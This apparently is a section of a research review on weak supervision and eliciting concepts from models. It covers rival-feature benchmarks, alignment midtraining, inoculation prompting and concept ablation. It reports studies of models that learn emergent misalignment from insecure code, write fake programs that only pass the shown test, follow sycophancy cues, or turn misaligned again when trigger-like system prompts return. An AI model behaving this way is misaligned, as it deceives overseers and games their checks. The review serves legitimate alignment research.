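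Wen and colleagues also designed a task to defeat their method, ICM. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and always counted that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. They explain that the concept isn't salient, because a pretrained model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

The test is less informative about salience than that suggests. A person with the same poems and instructions would fail too, because neither reveals the preference. The test shows that a method without labels can't guess an arbitrary preference. Truth differs from a preference for the sun because the instructions can name it. The harder question is what happens when the instructions name the intended concept but another concept is more salient to the model.

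### Adding a rival to the benchmark

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier tests were too easy because no feature in them was more salient than truth. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in research programmes linked to it, tested label-free methods and probes trained on easy labelled data. They didn't run ICM, but they included a prompting method that needs less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels in earlier work.

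One experiment used pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one correct and one wrong, with Llama 3.1 at 8 billion parameters. The model had to say which was correct. The researchers then gave one solution in each pair, picked at random, an extra feature that had nothing to do with correctness:

- For sycophancy, the prompt added that a professor had given the same answer.
- For punctuation, the solution gained extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
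- For tense, the solution was in the past or future tense.

The sycophancy cue lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their accuracy on the unmodified problems with the punctuation cue, and within 2 points with the tense cue. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the cues differ in salience, and that a more salient cue is more likely to displace correctness.

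The other experiments used competing features that occur naturally in the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements from a fact-checking website, labelled for accuracy and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly followed political leaning, as it should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, all but one family of methods agreed more with leaning than with accuracy. The results were similar for a set of online comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, all the methods except the low-compute prompting method matched labels for toxicity at least as well as labels for explicitness.

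GPT-3 also tended to follow its favoured rule when instructions named the other one, but there the examples fitted both rules. Here only the instruction indicated the task, and for most methods it wasn't enough. If a supervisor uses a label-free method, telling the model to look for correctness may not stop the method from sorting her 1,000 hard answers by tone.

### What ensembles and easy labels add

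The normalisation step in CCS subtracts averages to remove the difference between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting pairs of activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, to reduce the influence of the feature behind the clusters. Canavan and colleagues tried this with the professor's answer in the prompt, and it did not appreciably improve on the original step.

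They hoped that truth might be among the several most prominent features even if it isn't the top one, so they combined up to 256 probes into an ensemble. They also hoped that a few easy labels, on plain statements about which of two numbers is larger, could help pick out truth.

In the version that joins both ideas, each probe gets a weight that depends on its score *s* on the easy statements, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

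weight ∝ e^((*s* − 0.5) / 0.1)

A probe with a perfect score then gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of a probe at chance, and about 2.7 times the weight of one that scores 0.9. Another version uses no labels and takes a majority vote of the probes, flipping any probe that disagrees with the majority so far. A third trains a single probe jointly on the CCS loss for the hard data and an ordinary supervised loss for the easy data.

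These techniques helped in some cases, but none worked reliably. In a summary of their paper, Canavan and colleagues report that ensembles built from principal components avoided political leaning on LIAR but not the rival feature in the online comments.

The choice of easy data matters because it affects the weights. On the supervisor's 100 labelled answers, a probe for tone and a probe for correctness would both score 1 and receive equal weight. Number comparisons avoid this problem because they don't mention professors or political parties, but a probe that works for comparing 51 with 15 may work poorly on long arguments.

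The methods also did poorly on Canavan and colleagues' two other challenges. Most were poor at spotting malicious computer commands after training on almost entirely safe ones. None was much more confident about mathematics than about political opinions with no right answer.

### Salience inferred from the winner

Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that most methods followed political leaning because it is more salient than factual correctness. But their evidence that it is more salient is that most methods followed it. Without a separate measure of salience, no result could disprove the claim that these methods find the most salient feature.

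Other explanations fit some of the same results. In most text, a professor who answers a school problem is probably right, so a model that moves towards the professor's answer is using reasonable evidence. Nothing in the unlabelled data shows that this professor is right only half the time. Extra exclamation marks and a change of tense give no such evidence, so the three cues may differ in usual reliability as well as prominence. With LIAR, a small model may know too little to check many of the statements, while political leaning is often clear from the wording. The model could then learn political leaning instead of accuracy because it lacks the information to judge accuracy, not because it has that information and uses something else.

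Some of the earlier evidence is less circular. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the activations, the reviews grouped mainly by the added word and only secondarily by sentiment. For the method that classifies by the top principal component, this grouping only restates the result. But the CCS loss has no term for how much the activations vary in a direction, and CCS still agreed with that method more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. CCS's tendency to find high-variance directions is therefore an empirical finding, and researchers can measure variance without first running CCS.

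A stricter test of the ease-of-extraction explanation would measure how many bits a probe needs to learn each feature, as Lovering and colleagues did for BERT. On LIAR, someone could train one probe on labels for political leaning and another on labels for truth, and compare the bits each needs. If the explanation is right, label-free methods should follow the feature that needs fewer bits, and the gaps in bits for the professor, the punctuation and the tense should fall in the same order as the losses in accuracy. If truth needed fewer bits on LIAR and the methods still sorted statements by party, the explanation would be wrong.

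## Raising the salience of the intended concept before using weak labels

Most of the label-free methods that Canavan and colleagues tested followed political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. If this happened because political leaning was more salient, a developer could try to change what is salient before or during training on labels. Yang and Park copied activations into a model from one that already generalized correctly, but someone supervising hard answers has no such model to copy from. Other researchers have used extra text, instructions or edits to the activations.

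### Training on the task's text alone

Burns and colleagues got their worst results in reward modelling, where the students recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. They tried to make the task more salient with generative fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the text of the task's inputs without any labels. They cite an earlier finding that a language model trained this way on online reviews comes to represent sentiment clearly.

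Their data were conversations with ChatGPT, each with at least two candidate replies that people had ranked. They ignored the rankings and trained the student to predict every reply, then fine-tuned it on weak labels as before. Because the student learned to predict even the replies people had ranked worst, this first step shouldn't in principle have taught it which replies people preferred.

The extra training also improved the models fine-tuned on correct labels, so Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling model the same extra training. For example, suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 61% and the ceiling model 70%, so the student recovers 10% of the gap. If generative fine-tuning raises the student to 63.6% and the ceiling to 72%, the student recovers 3.6 of 12 points, or 30%. Measured against the old ceiling, it would appear to recover 36%.

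With the adjusted ceiling, the actual gain was about 10 to 20 points. Generative fine-tuning combined with stopping at the highest true accuracy, which requires correct labels, brought the total to 30–40%, close to the results on the other tasks.

Burns and colleagues also worry about leakage, because people or stronger models may have written some of the replies. A student that learns to predict a stronger model's text might pick up some of that model's ability. A developer supervising the most capable model would have no stronger model to use. Burns and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with replies from weaker models only.

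Generative fine-tuning also gives the developer little control over what becomes salient, since it strengthens whatever helps predict the text. If the supervisor with 100 labelled answers trained her model on the text of all 1,100 answers, tone might become more salient along with correctness, because tone affects word choice throughout an answer. The reward-modelling experiment measured the result of weak supervision, not the salience of people's preferences, so the extra training may have helped in some other way.

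### What a probe can read after fine-tuning on weak labels

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues measured how easily a linear probe could read the correct answer from a model's final-layer activations, averaging the results over some of their language tasks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe with correct labels on the base model | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe with correct labels | 78% |
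| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 6 points of the 10-point accuracy gap between the probe on the base model and full fine-tuning. It made the intended concept easier for a probe to read, even though some of the labels were wrong. After this fine-tuning, the probe was also noticeably more accurate than the answers of a student fine-tuned on weak labels in the ordinary way, so the student's activations contained information about the right answers that its outputs didn't use.

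This could happen because weak labels are right more often than not. Training on them strengthens the features that help match them, including correctness. Features that predict the supervisor's mistakes also help, so the student's outputs use both. A probe trained on correct labels can then give weight to correctness and ignore the features that predict mistakes.

A supervisor who lacks correct labels couldn't train that probe. Many directions in the activations would fit her weak labels about equally well, and the experiment used correct labels to choose among them. A probe trained on the weak labels could fit them better by using features that predict their mistakes, just as the student could. Burns and colleagues propose fine-tuning on weak labels first and then using a simple probe-based method to draw out the concept, but their experiment doesn't include such a method. EleutherAI tried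 using probes trained on weak labels, with poor results.

The probes also read only the final activations. Hermann and colleagues found that shape became harder to decode in the last layers of image networks, and something similar may happen in language models. The right answers may have been easy to decode from the middle layers before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning may only have preserved that information through to the final layer.

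### Retraining the last layer

Burns and colleagues compare their result with that of Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), who found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that models fine-tuned on biased data can give very biased outputs and still have strong linear representations of the intended concept.

This suggests a repair called deep feature reweighting, which keeps the trained network and replaces only its last layer. This layer computes a weighted sum of the activations, so retraining it is like fitting a linear probe. The new training set is small and group-balanced, meaning that every combination of label and shortcut is equally common. Suppose that in the original pictures 95% of water birds appear over water and 95% of land birds over land, so guessing from the background alone is right 95% of the time. In a balanced set, half of each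 kind of bird appears over each background, so guessing this way is right only 50% of the time and a new last layer gains nothing by using the background.

Retraining the final layer works only if the earlier layers have kept the intended concept. Du retrained the final layer of a network that had relied on digits, and this recovered only part of the missing accuracy on photographs. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied the method to realistic medical data and found that it could improve accuracy for the groups on which a model did worst, but remained susceptible to shortcuts.

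The supervisor could build a balanced set by rewording some of her 100 answers, so that half of the correct ones sound hesitant and half of the wrong ones sound confident. She can do this without judging any hard answers, but she first has to suspect that the model is relying on tone. If the model uses another shortcut that she hasn't balanced, the new last layer can still use it.

### Training on documents about the intended rule

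A developer could also train the model on text describing the intended concept before using any labels. In alignment midtraining, developers train a pretrained model on large numbers of synthetic documents about the rules or motives it should follow, then do ordinary fine-tuning. The documents are texts such as articles and memos, with no conversations between a user and an assistant. Developers hope that when later training data fit several rules, the model will learn the one described in the documents.

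Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this with an invented job in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model could choose the cheapest crew, or it could follow a charter that never mentions price and bases the choice on skill, recent workload and a series of tie-breakers. The researchers trained some models on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit and others on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned both groups on 8,192 assignments in which the two rules give the same crew, and tested them on assignments in which the rules give different crews.

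The table shows results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, after 190 million tokens of midtraining. In two of the conditions, the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that contradicted the documents.

| Documents about | Fine-tuning examples | Test choices that match the documents |
|---|---|---|
| the charter | all fit both rules | 90% |
| the charter | 2% fit only profit | 13% |
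| profit | all fit both rules | 92% |
| profit | 2% fit only the charter | 46% |

When the examples were all ambiguous, the documents determined which rule the model used. This is strong evidence that text can change a rule's salience, because the fine-tuning data were the same in both cases. But 164 examples were enough to undo most of the effect.

Marty and colleagues' compression theory gives a rough idea of the size of that effect. A rule that fails on 164 of 8,192 examples leaves about 1,160 bits unexplained, counting only whether the rule is right. On this theory, the charter documents gave the charter rule an advantage of less than 1,160 bits over the profit rule. The profit documents probably gave the profit rule an advantage close to 1,160 bits, since the choices after conflicting examples were almost evenly split. A larger advantage for the profit rule is plausible because that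 rule is simpler, and Baines and colleagues note that pretraining may already favour it.

The supervisor's mistakes could act as conflicting examples. Suppose the 100 answers include two that are correct but hesitant, and she wrongly rejects both. Those two labels fit the rule "accept if confident" and contradict the documents she has written about correctness. Weak labels are often wrong far more than 2% of the time. However, a mistake favours a shortcut only if the shortcut would give the same wrong label.

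Two models were trained on charter documents, one with and one without the conflicting examples. When questioned, both recited the charter and endorsed it at similar rates, but one followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%. Asking the models about their rules would not have revealed this difference, just as a model's recall of a fact doesn't show that it can build on it.

Documents were also a weak substitute for fine-tuning examples. In a further experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time after reading charter documents and 19% after reading unrelated text. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with the same amount of general description.

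The training method also mattered. After training on ambiguous examples, the charter-trained version of a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model was 34 points more likely than a control to follow the charter. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning, which rewards good assignments, the difference was only 8 points and both versions mostly chose the cheaper crew. In a variant where the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheaper crew.

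Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, in a simple fictional setting, and they say that companies may have better methods than the public ones used in the study. They also summarise other results from 2026, which are mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes its intended character. This improved behaviour in test situations not covered in training, and the improvement could survive later reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effects tended to disappear when models were later trained to reason, and they found no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

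It is also unclear when to add the documents during training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which added documents about compassion after pretraining, suggests that the last things a model learns may be more salient. But it also cites a finding by Tice and colleagues that such text is somewhat less effective near the end of training than when mixed in throughout.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

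Instead of making the intended concept more salient, a developer can supply the unwanted one in the prompt, so that the model no longer learns it from the labels. Two teams developed this method, inoculation prompting, at the same time and published papers with the same main title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Inoculation Prompting* with a model that should learn to write in capital letters but not in Spanish.

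Researchers rewrote the solutions to short mathematics problems in capitalised Spanish. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on these solutions learned to use both Spanish and capitals, and did so on unrelated questions too. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning on the same solutions with an instruction such as "You always speak in Spanish" before every problem, and removed the instruction for the test.

| Instruction during training | Spanish at test | Capitals at test |
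|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes |
| Always speak in Spanish | almost never | often |
| Always capitalise | yes | almost never |

As in the worked example with confident answers, the original solutions could fit two rules about language, "always write Spanish" and "write Spanish when told to". If the prompt doesn't include an instruction to write Spanish, only the first rule fits. If it does, both fit, and a pretrained model already follows the second.

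Tan and colleagues explain the effect in a similar way. Training changes a model more when the model gives the training data a low probability, and the instruction makes Spanish highly probable. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model would answer in Spanish with a probability of 0.001 by default and 0.99 with the instruction. The choice of language then adds about 10 bits to the loss on each solution without the instruction and 0.014 bits with it, which leaves almost no loss for a general preference for Spanish to reduce. The instruction doesn't make the capitals any more probable, so the model still learns to use them. Shah and colleagues' networks stopped learning complex features for a related reason, since a simple feature had already removed nearly all the error.

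### Tests on shortcuts

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on data where a shortcut succeeds. In one test, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on programming solutions written only to pass the one test case shown in the problem, for example by returning the expected answer without calculating anything. The training prompts included an instruction to write exactly this kind of code. Afterwards, the model wrote more correct programs and fewer fake ones than a model trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also did better than before fine-tuning, even though all the solutions it was trained on were fake. The researchers think it still learned correct syntax and how to follow the task format from them.

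They also used restaurant reviews with sentiment scores from 0 to 4. In the training set, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and the others scored 0, 1 or 2. The test set reversed this pattern. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters lost accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, but regained most of it when the training prompt said that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt attributed the higher sentiment to another category, such as food.

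Both tests are easier than the supervisor's problem in one respect. Ambiance narrows the score to two or three possibilities, which leaves 1 to 1.6 bits per review for the model to learn from the review itself (assuming the remaining scores are equally common). But if every confident answer in the supervisor's data is correct and every hesitant one is wrong, the instruction "accept confident answers" explains all 100 labels, so training may teach neither that rule nor correctness. The result at test time would then depend on how well the model judges answers without her labels. That may be good enough, but her labels wouldn't have improved it.

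### Keeping a bad habit narrow

Tan and colleagues' main practical test was on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful answers from one field becomes harmful in others. They trained on programming answers with hidden security flaws. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced harmful answers to unrelated questions, though the model still wrote insecure code. Earlier work had needed an added training penalty to keep such a model to the narrow rule.

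The same instruction worked for models trained to cheat on tasks and, more surprisingly, for models trained on odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Answers expressing these tastes aren't harmful, yet models trained on them also became misaligned. Tan and colleagues suggest that the models associated the answers with bad intent, and that the instruction accounted for the association.

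### How well the explanation holds up

If the instruction works by making the trait unsurprising, only instructions that describe the trait should help. Tan and colleagues found this with insecure code. The general instruction about malice and a specific one about subtle errors in code reduced misalignment, but a meaningless string did not, nor did a near copy of the specific instruction with the mention of errors removed.

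They also gave phrases new meanings by first training a small model to answer in Spanish when the prompt said "You are Bob" and in capitals when it said "You are Alice". When they then trained the model on capitalised Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than an instruction to use capitals, so the result only partly supports the explanation.

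Wichers and colleagues tested the related prediction that the instructions producing the most unwanted behaviour before training protect best against learning it. The correlations between the two effects were 0.90 for the ambiance shortcut, 0.69 for rude replies, and 0.57 for both fake programming solutions in a Mixtral model and agreement with users' wrong answers.

Two of their results don't fit this pattern. In the small Qwen model, none of the instructions produced fake solutions before training, perhaps because it was a base model that didn't follow instructions, but the instructions still reduced the number of fake solutions afterwards. In Mixtral, including an example of a fake solution in the prompt produced no fake solutions before training, but it was still among the better ways of preventing them. The model may also learn during training to connect the trait with whatever is in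 the prompt, even if the prompt didn't elicit the trait at first.

The wording can matter in ways the explanation doesn't predict. Telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution were correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it were.

### The trait comes back with the right prompt

If training connects the trait with the prompt, a similar prompt should bring the trait back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction about a malicious assistant. The model gave few harmful answers without a system prompt. It gave many more with some harmless system prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model.

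Another experiment used 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with about 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler in 31% of its replies when asked its name in the format used in training. When the training data included the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of replies with no system prompt. When the researchers put the prompt back, nearly all replies claimed to be Hitler. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also restored the behaviour in a substantial share of replies. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked better, and only prompts very close to it restored the behaviour.

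Inoculation thus replaces one ambiguity with another. Every example in the insecure-code data had the same system prompt, so the data fit both a rule of misbehaving when told to be evil and a rule of misbehaving whenever a system prompt describes the model's character. The results suggest that the models learned something between the two. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which used an invented word in the inoculation prompt, reports that even a prompt denying the condition often brought out misaligned behaviour. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) likewise warns that restoring the phrase or a close paraphrase can reactivate the behaviour.

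The problem can be smaller when the model writes its own training answers. Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the same instruction. Under that instruction, about 12% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with about 22% after training on another model's answers. Prompts that resembled the instruction or stated its opposite produced no misalignment. Training on self-written answers also helped a DeepSeek model but not a Qwen model. Including the model's reasoning in the training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

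Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more willing to do the unwanted thing on request, and one of these became more willing to follow harmful instructions in general. Inoculation may also wear off with longer training. When the data didn't contain the unwanted behaviour, adding the instruction didn't significantly hurt performance on the tasks they measured, though it made one model worse at following instructions. In Tan and colleagues' first example, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its learning of all-caps writing, though this didn't happen in a Qwen model.

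### Removing the concept from the activations

Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), works on the activations and leaves the prompts and labels unchanged. Researchers look for directions in a model's activations that represent an unwanted concept, then remove those directions while the model is fine-tuning. If *v* is such a direction, with length 1, and *h* is the list of activations, the edited activations are

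*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

Here *h* · *v* is the amount of the concept in *h*. If *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), the edit gives (0, 4). The model then has to fit the labels using only the second number.

An inoculation prompt supplies the unwanted concept, so training doesn't need to strengthen it, whereas ablation makes the concept unavailable. According to Wichers and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2025) do the equivalent of inoculation by steering a model's activations towards an unwanted behaviour during training, so that the model doesn't adopt the behaviour itself. Morwani and colleagues' method for small networks is closer to ablation, because they trained a second network on inputs without the directions that the first one used.

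For the supervisor with 100 answers, ablation has an advantage over an inoculation prompt. If she ablates tone, her labels can still teach the model correctness, because no instruction already accounts for them. But ablation removes only what the chosen directions capture, so the model can still use tone if it also represents it elsewhere. Ablation also removes part of the intended concept if the direction for confidence carries some information about correctness, which is plausible because correct answers often sound more confident in ordinary text.

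### Someone has to name the concept

Midtraining requires a description of the right rule, while balanced data, inoculation and ablation require someone to identify the wrong one. Wichers and colleagues list this as a limitation of inoculation, since a developer who doesn't foresee an unwanted behaviour can't write an instruction to produce it. Generative fine-tuning doesn't require anyone to specify either rule, so it can't favour correctness over tone.

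The instruction doesn't always have to name the behaviour exactly. Tan and colleagues trained a model to be misaligned only when a particular string appeared in the user's message. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token", without saying which, prevented most of the misalignment. The instruction about malice also worked on three quite different datasets. But telling the model only that it would learn an unusual behaviour was much less effective, and in the restaurant reviews specific instructions worked better than vague ones. So a developer needs to know roughly what kind of thing is going wrong.

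She also needs a way to check the result. Wichers and colleagues choose instructions by measuring how much unwanted behaviour each one produces, which is possible for fake programs because extra test cases expose them. Tone is also fairly easy to check by rewording answers. The human simulator described by Christiano and colleagues is harder to check. She could use its rule, "answer as your supervisor would", as an inoculation prompt and leave it out at test time. But the simulator and an honest model differ only on inputs that she misjudges, so she would have no reliable labels to show whether the prompt had worked.
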